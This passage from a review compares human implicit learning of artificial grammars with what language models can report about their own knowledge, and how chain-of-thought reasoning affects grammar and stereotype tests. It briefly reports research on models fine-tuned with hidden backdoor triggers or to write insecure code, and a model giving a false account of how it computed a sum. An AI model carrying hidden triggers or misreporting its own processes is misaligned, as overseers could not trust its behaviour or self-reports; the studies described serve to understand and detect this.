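Here *s* varies between people with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are independent random errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average speed gain is 100 milliseconds. Among the simulated people with awareness scores of zero or less, it is still about 70 milliseconds. The same memory contributes to both scores, even though these people look like unconscious learners. Many of them had bad luck on the awareness test, where chance affects scores much more than memory does. *Regressive research* discusses this problem in more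 detail. A 2023 reply, *Progressing, not regressing*, offers a correction that kept false positives at the usual 5 percent in simulations.

Whether a study detects awareness also depends on the statistical test. Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues (2026) point out in *Increasing power for detecting awareness* that a group can average 50 percent when some participants are consistently above chance and others consistently below. They designed tests of whether everyone in a sample is guessing and applied them to 79 effects from studies of unconscious perception. The new tests detected awareness in six effects where standard tests did not, but missed it in three where standard tests found it.

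Vadillo and colleagues conclude that learning in the search task is conscious. Their results undermine the claim that participants were completely unaware, but a small average effect could come from a few people who recognized a few arrangements, and it does not show that conscious knowledge produced the whole gain in speed. The review did not cover artificial grammars, so its 0.31 figure cannot be applied to them. Small samples are also a problem for artificial grammar studies, however, including the finding that people with amnesia judge strings normally.

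### How people study the strings

How people study may affect how aware they are of learning. In *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge after Limited Exposure to Artificial Grammars*, Lavrova and Scolari (2025) had 64 students retype 50 strings of an "alien language" while each string stayed on the screen, to remove any reason to memorize them. Half saw a simple grammar and half a complex one. Both groups then judged 54 percent of new strings correctly, reliably above chance but lower than in most experiments where people memorize the strings. They accepted 60 percent of the legal strings, but also 55 percent of the illegal ones.

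No participant could state a meaningful rule, which by Arthur Reber's original standard would make the learning implicit. The confidence ratings give a less clear result:

| Accuracy | Low confidence | Medium confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple grammar | 52% | 56% | 53% |
| Complex grammar | 49% | 53% | 59% |

Neither group scored above chance at low confidence, so neither met the guessing criterion. With the complex grammar, people were more accurate when highly confident, which suggests some conscious knowledge. With the simple grammar, accuracy did not vary reliably with confidence. That might mean the knowledge was unconscious, or that there was too little of it to measure.

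In a 2008 study, Esther van den Bos and Fenna Poletiek used the same grammars but had people recall the strings. Those participants did score above chance when their confidence was low, though a group that had looked for rules did not. Memorizing may therefore produce more unconscious knowledge than retyping. But this compares separate experiments, and Lavrova and Scolari's lowest confidence level was "probably", which is slightly more confident than a guess.

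### Unconscious and abstract are separate questions

Arthur Reber claimed that what people learn is both unconscious and abstract. Shanks and St. John treat these as separate claims, because either can be true without the other. The small grammar gives an example of each combination:

| | Tied to particular letters | Abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious | Remembering that TPXS was on the list | Stating that the opening letter determines which letter can repeat |
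| Unconscious | Accepting TPPPXS because it feels familiar, without knowing that its pairs are the reason | Applying the opening-letter rule to new letters without being able to state it |

People may fail to state a rule because they know it unconsciously or because they know only fragments, so poor verbal reports cannot show that knowledge is abstract. In Gómez's 1997 study, only people with enough explicit knowledge of the rules could transfer what they had learned to new letters, so successful transfer cannot show that knowledge is unconscious. *Unconscious knowledge* (Augusto, 2011) omits abstractness from a list of features that unconscious knowledge generally seems to have, because abstractness does not fit many cases outside rule learning.

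The evidence is weakest for knowledge that is both unconscious and abstract. Patients with amnesia respond normally to familiar fragments, which is some evidence of unconscious knowledge, but of knowledge tied to particular letters. Kuhn and Dienes's study of tunes comes closer to supporting Reber's claim, because familiar fragments could not explain the result and people did not need to think about rules to say which tunes they liked. But liking a tune does not show that a listener was unaware of the pattern.

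## What language models can report about what they have learned

Arthur Reber's participants could use a grammar that they could not describe. A language model may do the opposite and state a rule correctly without using it, because its training text contains other people's descriptions of grammars, sonnets and long addition. Researchers therefore have to compare the model's statements with its behavior. Shanks and St. John's information and sensitivity criteria for awareness tests apply to these comparisons too.

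### Sentence probabilities and direct questions

Researchers can measure a model's grammatical preferences without asking it anything, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one detail. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model that has learned English agreement should assign a higher probability to "The moon emerges" than to "The moon emerge".

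In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy compared reading models' probabilities directly with asking models for their judgments. The probabilities were generally more accurate, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from word prediction. The models seemed to have knowledge that they could use but not report.

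A model can also fail such a question because it has not learned a word the question uses. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, imagine a model trained on text that never contains the word "grammatical". It would have learned as much about sentence structure as any other model, but it could not answer whether a sentence was grammatical, so the question fails the sensitivity demand for that model.

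Probabilities have a different weakness because they depend on what a sentence means as well as on its grammar. Suppose people write about one moon emerging 100 times as often as about several, and leave the final *s* off the verb in 2 percent of the sentences about one moon. For every "The moons emerge", there will be 98 cases of "The moon emerges" and two of "The moon emerge". The ungrammatical sentence is then twice as common as "The moons emerge", but 49 times rarer than "The moon emerges". GPT-2 does give "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge".

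Hu and colleagues therefore predicted that probabilities would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences much better within minimal pairs than across unrelated sentences. GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in about 80 percent of English pairs. When the researchers pooled the sentences, a random grammatical one scored higher than a random ungrammatical one at most 75 percent of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. Even a model that knew the grammar perfectly would show some overlap between the two groups, because it would still give unlikely messages low probabilities. Some critics nevertheless see the overlap as evidence that models lack a notion of grammaticality.

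*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared the two methods in 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights. The study used 1,048 minimal pairs and eight ways of asking, such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" All the models scored above chance with both methods. Models with fewer than 70 billion weights scored higher when judged by their probabilities, while larger ones scored higher when judged by their answers, so the gap Hu and Levy found does not hold for all models.

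The two methods often disagreed about which pairs were hard. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The average kappa was about 0.25. If both methods were right on 90 percent of pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82 percent of pairs by chance. A kappa of 0.25 would raise that only to 86.5 percent.

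A model's answers could agree well with its own probabilities even if it had no special access to them, because models trained on similar text tend to agree with each other. Song and colleagues therefore compared each model with closely related ones, including models that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a closely related model. The researchers found no such advantage, even in a simpler task where models chose which of two words better continued a text. Some of those texts were nonsense or random words, so that answers and probabilities could not agree just by both being correct.

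This comparison meets the information demand well, because both methods use the same sentences. The models' high scores on direct questions also show that they understood the questions. The study still failed to find an effect, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might behave differently. But the result does suggest that a large model's correct answers about grammar come partly from something other than the preferences that guide its writing, perhaps from the many discussions of grammar in its training text.

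Two measures of what the same person has learned can also give different results. Cleeremans and Dienes describe a 1996 study by Jiménez, Méndez and Cleeremans in which some of what people had learned about a sequence affected their reaction times but did not help them generate the sequence.

### The wrong account of an addition

Models can also give a plausible but false account of how they reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a network that imitates the model's calculations with parts that are easier to interpret, then tested their findings by changing the corresponding activity in the model itself. The model reached 95 by combining two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that determined from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5.

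When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Schools teach this method, and it would have been the most common one in the explanations of addition that the model was trained on. Learning to add and learning to explain addition are different tasks in next-token training, and nothing in that training requires the explanation to match the calculation.

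Cleeremans and Dienes cite a 1977 article in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people, too, often reconstruct their accounts of their own behavior. A person asked the researchers' question might also have given the standard justification for 95 without meaning to describe their own thinking. The question was about the right knowledge, but it was a single question and easy to interpret as a request for a justification, so the example does not show that the model could never report its method. The tracing technique is also approximate, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

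### Correct definitions and failed applications

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could apply concepts that they defined correctly. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. They then had three further tasks:

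1. **Classify.** Decide whether something is an example of the concept.
2. **Generate.** Produce an example that meets certain constraints.
3. **Edit.** Change or complete something so that it becomes an example, or stops being one.

After defining a concept correctly, models still failed about 28 percent of the classification tasks and 40 percent of both the generation and editing tasks. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly identified the word as non-rhyming.

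Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. A few well-chosen questions, which the researchers call a keystone, can therefore establish that a person understands the concept. If models misunderstand in other ways, they can pass the same questions without understanding it. The researchers call this "potemkin" understanding, after the fake villages built to impress visitors.

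A critical LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorize definitions they cannot apply. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people, so the size of the human gap between defining and applying a concept is unknown. They also tested a stricter keystone that required several correct classifications as well as the definition, but this only modestly improved the models' performance on further questions.

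Another criticism in the post is that the published rates are doubled. According to the original paper, this is true only of the classification rate, which is reported as 0.55 on a scale where guessing would score 1. The post also halves the rates for generation and editing, so its figure of 20 percent for them is too low. The criticism of the psychology examples is more serious. Hired experts labeled 40 comments from a Reddit forum for biases such as the sunk cost fallacy, and some of the models' errors might be reasonable disagreements about ambiguous comments.

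The information demand raises another problem, because a definition and its application may require different skills. Completing a rhyme takes knowledge of how words sound, which a model trained on text has to infer mostly from spelling. GPT-4o may have understood the ABAB scheme but been unable to find a suitable rhyme. Its definition would still be a poor guide to its poems, but the failure would not show that its concept of rhyme was incoherent.

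Mancoridis and colleagues looked for incoherence more directly by having models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asking them in a separate query which it was. This test needs no human comparison or outside labels. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time, and o3-mini less than 2 percent. The low rate for o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, suggests that the problem is not serious in all models.

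In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) ran a similar test with abstract rules. They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a solver sees a few colored grids before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. They gave models five more tasks for each puzzle: writing a program that carried out the rule, telling correct pairs of grids from incorrect ones, creating a new pair, repairing a faulty one, and working backward from a transformed grid to a possible original.

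The program is a much better report than a verbal definition because it has to specify the whole rule, and the researchers could run it on hundreds of grids to check it. The five models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63 to 89 percent of the original puzzles but passed all five added tasks on only 21 to 58 percent. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1 to 8 percent. Models also often contradicted the rule in their own program, even when the program was correct.

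These low scores partly reflect the strict standard. A model with a 90 percent chance of passing each task would pass all five only 59 percent of the time if the results were independent. Each task also began in a new conversation, so a model had to work out the rule again and could settle on a different one. Performance also varied between runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. Beger and colleagues mostly used low reasoning settings, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. Their results show that models could state a rule correctly without using it consistently across conversations. In Loo and colleagues' study, GPT-4's rules and labels nearly always agreed, but it gave both in the same conversation.

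### Describing what fine-tuning taught

Models can sometimes report a regularity they learned only from examples. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on facts that jointly implied something no single example stated. One model learned the distances between familiar cities and a place known only by a code number. It could then identify the place as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. Other models were trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and could then write its definition. The training examples were not in the prompt and the models wrote no reasoning before they answered, so the answers must have depended on how fine-tuning had changed their weights.

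This is close to what Reber's participants could not do. The models' success was unreliable, though, especially for smaller models or complex structures. The models could also already name the functions and cities. A model that can connect a code number to "Paris" may not be able to describe an unfamiliar grammar with no name, such as the four-state grammar used here. Fine-tuning a model on strings from that grammar and then asking which letters can follow TP would be a fairer comparison with Reber's task.

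In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether models could describe their own new tendencies. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to always choose the riskier gamble, using training text that never mentioned risk-taking. The model then described itself with words such as "bold". Another model, trained to write code with security flaws, said its code was insecure. Some models had a backdoor, so they behaved differently when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. They could sometimes tell that they had one, but by default could not say what the trigger was. This resembles cases in which people know that a judgment is right without knowing why.

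Song and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning a model on insecure code may make descriptions of insecure code more likely, because the model's original training text already links the two. The model would then describe itself correctly without using information about its own behavior.

This explanation works less well for *Self-Interpretability* (2025), in which Dillon Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between things such as apartments and loans, using random weights for each attribute. A model might learn to weight natural light three times as heavily as quiet. No text gives those weights, yet the models could report them with some accuracy. Training the models to report some of their preferences made them more accurate about others. The study meets both demands unusually well because the researchers asked about the same quantities that governed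 the choices, on a scale fine enough to reveal partial knowledge.

A model might still produce such a report by imagining a few choices and noting what it would pick. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues considered this kind of self-simulation as an explanation for their results. They fine-tuned models to predict facts about the models' own answers, such as the second character of the reply they would give to a question. The models predicted these facts better than other models trained on the same facts. But they failed on properties of longer answers, which would be hard to simulate in a single pass through the network. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway their answers, and the training did not clearly improve their scores on other tests of self-knowledge.

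Song and colleagues point out that the compared models differed considerably. Even without special access to itself, a model might predict itself best because the other model is too different to predict it well. Comparing it with a very similar model, as they did for grammar, would be a stronger test. The models in *Looking Inward* were also trained to report on themselves, unlike those in the grammar study, so the ability may exist only after such training.

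### A second network that observes the first

Cleeremans had long argued that a system can learn a regularity without being able to report it. The simple recurrent network that learned Reber's grammar developed patterns that matched the grammar's states, but it could use them only to predict the next letter. Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith called this kind of knowledge "in" the network rather than "for" it. *Consciousness and metarepresentation* (Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali, 2007) borrows their distinction and proposes that a second network has to learn to represent the first one's internal states before the knowledge is available for other uses.

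Two simulations used a network that learned to recognize digits and a second network that received the activity of its hidden units. In the simpler simulation, the second network only had to reproduce the first network's state. In the other, it placed bets, and learned to bet high when the first network was right and low when it was wrong. Early in training it nearly always bet low, which worked because the first network was usually wrong. Once the first network was right half the time, this strategy no longer helped, and the bets fell to chance. As the first network improved further, the second bet high more often and its bets improved. A good betting record can therefore come from tracking how often answers are right overall, without distinguishing the right answers from the wrong ones.

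Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, applied the idea to the wagering experiment by Persaud and colleagues. Their first network learned to reproduce letter strings from a grammar. For each string, a second network received the difference between the first network's input and output, and used it to choose a bet. The second network had already learned to bet on random patterns, so it had to apply a general skill to strings it had never encountered. They trained some of the first networks briefly, to represent people who had only memorized strings, and others for longer, to represent people who had been told the rules.

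The published results allow a comparison of bets after right and wrong answers:

| | Correct judgments | High bets when right | High bets when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People not told the rules | 81% | 45% | 33% |
| Networks, short training | 72% | 51% | 30% |
| People told the rules | 73% | 73% | 27% |
| Networks, long training | 98% | 65% | 25% |

In both people and networks, bets distinguished right from wrong answers better in the second condition. The simulation matches the human experiment less well in other ways. Persaud and colleagues had kept people's accuracy from rising by showing the strings more briefly, while the networks with long training made almost no errors. Those networks would have done better by always betting high, which would have won 98 percent of the time. The simulation shows that a network can learn to evaluate another network's answers and do so on new material.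 It doesn't show that people do it in the same way, and the researchers themselves supplied the comparison between input and output.

A language model has no separate observer, but its later layers receive the results of its earlier ones and could learn to act as one. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate, before trying a question, whether they could answer it. The estimates were good on familiar kinds of questions, but this ability only partly carried over to new kinds. The task resembles the wagering task, and it satisfies the information demand only for knowledge about accuracy, since a model could learn which kinds of questions are hard without observing its own state.

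Researchers can test whether a model's reports depend on its internal state by changing that state directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey added the activity pattern for a particular concept to a model's internal activity, then asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time, and it almost never claimed to notice one when Lindsey had added nothing. Its correct reports depended on its internal state, since nothing in the prompt revealed the concept. Because the test misses about four cases in five, a model's failure to report something does not show that it cannot report it.

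None of these studies can settle whether a model is conscious. Cleeremans and colleagues propose that conscious experience arises when a system learns about its own representations and cares about what happens to it, but this is one theory among several. Pasquali and colleagues state that their betting networks are not conscious. Confidence ratings work as evidence about people because researchers already assume that people have experiences and ask only which knowledge is part of them. That assumption is disputed for models. A model also learns to talk about guessing and knowing from people's descriptions of their own experience, and developers then train it further in how to talk about itself. It could therefore say "I was only guessing" whether or not it experienced anything, and a failure to report a rule would not show that it had no experience.

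## When deliberate reasoning helps and when it hurts

Putting knowledge into words can change how well people use it. In 1976 Arthur Reber had some participants look for the rules behind a set of letter strings while others only memorized the strings. Those who memorized the strings learned more of the rules. Reber proposed that people learn complex structures best when they are not trying to work them out.

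Such instructions affect how people study, so the rule-seekers may have paid less attention to the strings. Fallshore and Schooler (1993), in *Post-encoding Verbalization Impairs Transfer on Artifical Grammar Tasks*, avoided this problem by waiting until everyone had memorized the same 15 strings. One group then spent four minutes writing down the rules they had picked up, while the other wrote down the rules of a sport. Both groups then sorted 88 cards, which showed 22 legal and 22 illegal strings twice each. The people who had written about the strings got 47.7 cards right on average (54 percent), and the others got 56.1 (64 percent).

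The groups had only 10 and 11 people. The reported statistics are compatible with a true difference of about 1 to 15 cards, so the experiment is weak evidence about the size of the effect. It also doesn't show why the effect occurred. Writing may have made it harder for people to use what they had learned, as Fallshore and Schooler suggest, or they may have felt bound to follow the poor rules they had written down. In related work, the same researchers found that describing a face made people worse at recognizing faces of their own race but did not affect their recognition of faces of other races. Describing something may do the most harm when people know much more about it than they can put into words.

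### Looking for the right kind of rule

Other studies have found that looking for rules does no harm, or even helps. Mathews and colleagues found that it improved transfer to new letters. In *Intentional artificial grammar learning*, Van den Bos and Poletiek (2008) tested whether the search fails because people don't know what to look for. They removed the usual demand to memorize and search at the same time, and gave some participants more specific instructions. Only the participants who had to find out which letters could follow each other learned more than people who did not search. A conspicuous feature of the strings influenced what the other searchers learned, but had no effect on the group looking for which letters could follow each other.

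In the small grammar used earlier, someone with the specific instruction could list the pairs in TXS, TPXS, TPPXS, VPS and VXPS, such as TX, XS, TP and PX. Someone without it might notice that all the strings end in S, which would not help them reject TPS or VXS. The list of pairs would not help either, because every pair in those two strings is legal. The specific instruction directed people to fragments, so their higher scores do not show that deliberate search reveals the deeper structure of a grammar.

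The complexity of the grammar also matters. Van den Bos and Poletiek (2008), in *Effects of Grammar Complexity on Artificial Grammar Learning*, compared ten finite-state grammars and found that people who were not looking for rules did better overall than people who were. But the scores of those not looking for rules fell when predicting the next letter required more of the earlier ones, which contradicts the early idea that implicit learning works equally well for any structure. Both groups learned which letters could follow which at every level of complexity, so the advantage of not searching probably came from relations that span more than two letters, which are harder to spot and describe.

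Experimenters can also make a rule easier to see. In *Learning simple and complex artificial grammars*, Van den Bos and Poletiek (2015) let each letter stand for a color or shape, so a string described the wagons of a toy train. One group matched strings to pictures of trains, and another memorized the strings without pictures. The pictures improved judgments of new strings for the simple grammar but not reliably for the complex one. People who saw the pictures could also tell when they knew the answer, while the memorizers had some knowledge they were unaware of. Van den Bos and Poletiek suggest that the pictures drew attention to relations between letters. In an earlier thesis, *Implicit artificial grammar learning*, Van den Bos (2007) found that complexity hurt this kind of conscious learning as much as it hurt implicit learning.

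Deliberate search thus seems to help when people know what kind of rule to expect or when the rule is easy to see. Otherwise, they tend to settle on whatever stands out.

### Grammars with and without a chain of thought

Language models can also answer directly or write out their reasoning first, which is called a chain of thought. Developers usually expect this to improve the answers, and it often does in mathematics and logic. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for exceptions among tasks that people do worse when they think in words.

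One of these tasks is modeled on Fallshore and Schooler's experiment. A program generated 100 six-state finite-state grammars and produced 15 training strings, 22 legal test strings and 22 illegal ones from each. To make an illegal string, it replaced one letter of a legal string with another letter from the same grammar. Each of the 4,400 problems listed a grammar's 15 training strings and asked whether one new string followed the same rules. The model had to answer only "Yes" or "No" in one condition, and to reason before answering in the other.

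| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | −23.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% | −8.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | −8.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | −6.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 58.3% | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% | −2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% | 57.9% | −1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | +1.8 |

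Reasoning lowered the scores of seven of the eight models, but by very different amounts. Three of the Llama models dropped only about two points, but their direct answers were not far above chance, so their scores had little room to fall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with reasoning, but the difference was not significant. GPT-4o dropped the most, and it was also by far the best at answering directly.

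The largest gap in the study was between two different models. On 440 of the problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0 percent when it answered directly, while o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, scored 57.7 percent. Liu and colleagues could not turn off o1-preview's reasoning, so the gap of 36.3 points might partly reflect other differences in how OpenAI trained the two models. The models also sampled tokens with different amounts of randomness. A separate test on a 440-problem subset gives a cleaner comparison because it used only GPT-4o, whose score fell from 94.0 to 62.5 percent when it reasoned. Reasoning can therefore produce most of such a gap within a single model, although that subset covered only ten grammars.

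Reasoning still lowered accuracy on simpler grammars, until they became trivial. With five states, accuracy was 88.6 percent for direct answers and 76.6 percent with reasoning. With four, it was 83.7 and 66.5 percent. With three, it was 100 percent either way. The loss was larger with four states than with five, so the number of states alone does not predict it.

The researchers also tried to improve GPT-4o's reasoning. Changing the randomness of its output made almost no difference. They then had it write five chains of reasoning for each problem and vote five times on which was best, a version of the tree of thought method. This raised its score only from 62.5 to 64.6 percent. An instruction to look for legal pairs of letters, much like Van den Bos and Poletiek's specific instruction, raised its score to 68.4 percent. Liu and colleagues compare that figure with the results for all 4,400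 problems, although they ran the test on the subset of 440. On that subset, 68.4 percent is about 6 points above GPT-4o's original score with reasoning and about 26 points below its score when answering directly.

### What GPT-4o was probably doing without reasoning

As in Ma and Xu's finite-state task, each illegal string differed from a legal one by a single letter, so a model could detect most of them by noticing unfamiliar letter pairs. The experiment may therefore show that reasoning interferes with the use of familiar fragments, but it provides little evidence about how reasoning affects knowledge of deeper structure.

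One of GPT-4o's mistakes fits this reading. The test string, DGBDQC, is legal, and each of its five pairs of neighboring letters occurs somewhere in the training strings. A model that relied on pairs would have accepted it. But GPT-4o began its reasoning by wrongly stating that all the training strings had seven letters, and it rejected DGBDQC for having six. Nine of the 15 training strings had five or six letters.

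The results for GPT-4o and for people are also less comparable than the similar design suggests. Writing about the strings may have interfered with people's memory of them, but GPT-4o could still check the strings in its prompt while it reasoned.

### Tasks other than grammars

Liu and colleagues tested models on five more tasks on which thinking in words had impaired people, including face recognition. In the original human experiment, people who wrote a description of a robber's face later picked out the robber 38 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for people who did not. All six models given a similar task with images also did worse with reasoning, although one model's drop was not significant.

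Another task shows more clearly how reasoning can hurt a model's performance. Models had to learn to sort ten vehicles into two classes, with feedback after every answer. One feature, such as being suited to a cold climate, predicted the class for eight of the ten. The license plate identified each vehicle, so a model could also look up the answer it had received for that plate. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list to get every vehicle right when it answered directly, and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it often failed to get them all right within the limit of 15 passes, and its score levelled off at about eight out of ten, which is what the climate rule would give. Reasoning did help on the first pass, when the model had no earlier answers to look up.

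Here, better instructions solved the problem. When the researchers told GPT-4o to ignore the other features and check whether it had already seen the same plate, it got all ten right on the second pass in every trial, with or without reasoning. The plate rule is short and takes one comparison to follow. Applying the pair rule to the DGBDQC problem would mean reading 77 pairs from the training strings and checking five more against them. This difference may be why the instruction about pairs helped so little.

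On the first of the remaining three tasks, reasoning often made models better at recognizing that two statements were inconsistent. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53 to 94 percent on one set. On the second, most models got better at choosing the best of four apartments from long lists of features, which overwhelm human memory but fit easily into a prompt. On the third, a problem about tilting cups of water, reasoning made no reliable difference.

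To check whether human failures are a useful guide, Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 from an earlier review of chain-of-thought studies. In 100,000 random samples from the review, the average drop in performance was never as large as theirs. But their 50 results came from only six tasks, so they are not independent. The comparison makes it plausible that psychology can help find such failures, but showing how often it does would take many more tasks.

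### Three explanations and how to separate them

**The written rule is too simple.** A model may state a rule that covers the examples it has noticed, then follow the rule even where it is wrong. GPT-4o's mistake about seven-letter strings and its reliance on climate both fit this explanation. To test it, researchers could have the model write its rule as a program, run the program on the test strings and compare the results with the model's answers. If the explanation is correct, the model should make the same errors as its program, and giving it the true grammar should remove most of the loss in accuracy.

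**Reasoning discards many weak cues.** A direct answer can draw on the familiarity of every fragment at once, while a few sentences of reasoning mention only some of them. If this explanation is right, reasoning should help when familiarity is misleading. In the small grammar, for example, familiar pairs favor the illegal string TPS over the legal VXXPS. Reasoning should therefore make the model less likely to accept TPS and more likely to accept VXXPS, even while it lowers scores on problems like Liu's. An overly simple rule could help or hurt on these strings, depending on the rule.

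**Training favors explicit rules.** Developers reward models for correctly solving mathematics and programming problems, which usually have a clear rule. A model may then look for such a rule in material that doesn't have an obvious one. In Ma and Xu's study, o3-mini reported requiring an exact match with an example, a strategy that could also result from this training. To test this, researchers would need to give the same prompt to versions of one model from before and after its reasoning training. If the explanation is right, the later version should lose more accuracy. Comparing GPT-4o with o1-preview can't settle the question because the two models differ in too many other ways.

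Simple mistakes could also account for some of the loss. Liu and colleagues limited the reasoning to 1,000 tokens, which leaves little room to list and check dozens of pairs. If letting a model check the pairs with code raised its score to the level of its direct answers, the problem would lie in carrying out the method, not in choosing it. More capable models make fewer mistakes of this kind, so the loss in these 2024 models is a poor guide to how much current models would lose.

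### Reasoning and social stereotypes

Reasoning can also change answers that depend on associations between words. Psychologists often measure such associations in people with the Implicit Association Test, which compares how fast people sort words when different categories share a key. Some researchers think the results reflect which things people have often encountered together, and so depend on statistical learning. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) therefore expected reasoning to reduce these associations in models, much as it had reduced accuracy on artificial grammars.

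They used a version of the test for language models. In one item, the model receives a mixed list of words about careers and families and labels each with one of two names, such as Ben or Julia. The score is

(share of career words labeled Ben) + (share of family words labeled Julia) − 1

A score of 1 means every label follows the stereotype, −1 means every label goes against it, and 0 means no overall tendency. Apsel and Jones ran 15 such tests on stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, each 50 times with reasoning and 50 times without.

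| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row again compares two different models. The Claude row is better evidence, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The small change for Gemini was not significant.

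Apsel and Jones then repeated the test with words that have no social content. "Cause" and "restore" are neutral, but people tend to write about causing damage and restoring peace. Without reasoning, the models as a group reliably matched words like "restore" with pleasant words and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones. Reasoning made no significant difference in any model family. This experiment had far fewer runs than the stereotype experiment, so it could have missed a small effect, but the GPT and Claude scores moved slightly in the opposite direction.

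Reasoning therefore does not seem to weaken learned associations in general, which counts against the broadest version of the weak-cues explanation. Apsel and Jones suggest that developers' training against prejudice influences the answer more when a model reasons first. That training would not affect words like "restore". The lower scores might also be specific to this test, since a model could recognize a question about stereotypes and answer it carefully while still favoring one group in a less obvious task. Still, Claude Opus 4.1 scored more than three times as high with reasoning off as with it on, so the results of an audit in one setting can be badly wrong for a product that uses the other.

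## From patterns of words to meaning

Letter strings don't refer to anything, so success with them cannot show that a person or a model understands language. But what a real word refers to affects how people use it. For example, people write "drink the milk" far more often than "drink the chair". A learner who knows such patterns has some information about meaning, though researchers disagree about how much.

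### What children learn from the words around a word

Statistical learning seems to make it easier for infants to attach a meaning to a word, though it doesn't tell them what the word refers to. In 2007 Katharine Graf Estes and colleagues played 17-month-olds a stream of invented words like the one Saffran had used, then taught them names for objects. The infants learned a name if it was a word from the stream, but not if it was a part-word or used the syllables in a new order.

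*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that language models have a similar problem, because the tokens they receive are often only parts of words, and that people and models use similar statistical evidence to work out which pieces belong together. But a model trained only on text has no objects to attach the words to, so it has to get any information about meaning from other words.

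Sentences contain such information. Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, describe two experiments with children. In 1957 Roger Brown showed three- to five-year-olds a picture of hands kneading confetti in a bowl. Children who heard about "sibbing" took the word to mean the action, those who heard "any sib" took it to mean the stuff, and those who heard "a sib" took it to mean a thing. In 1990 Letitia Naigles found that two-year-olds took a new verb to mean causing something if it had an object, as in "the duck is gorping the bunny", but not otherwise.

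These children could see what the words might refer to, so they only needed the grammar to pick out one part of the scene. Without a scene, a reader can learn much less from a sentence. A reader of "He lorped it on the molp" can guess that lorping is a kind of putting, but not whether it means hanging, stacking or laying. If the sentence began "There was nowhere else to leave the car, so", a reader who knew about cars as well as grammar could work out that "lorped" probably means "parked".

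### Passages in invented words

Lupyan and Yang tested how well a language model could translate passages into ordinary English after a program had replaced nearly all the content words (mainly nouns, verbs and adjectives) with randomly chosen invented words. Within a passage, the program always replaced a given word with the same invented word, and it put back endings such as "-ed". It kept punctuation, capital letters, numbers and function words such as "the", "he" and "into".

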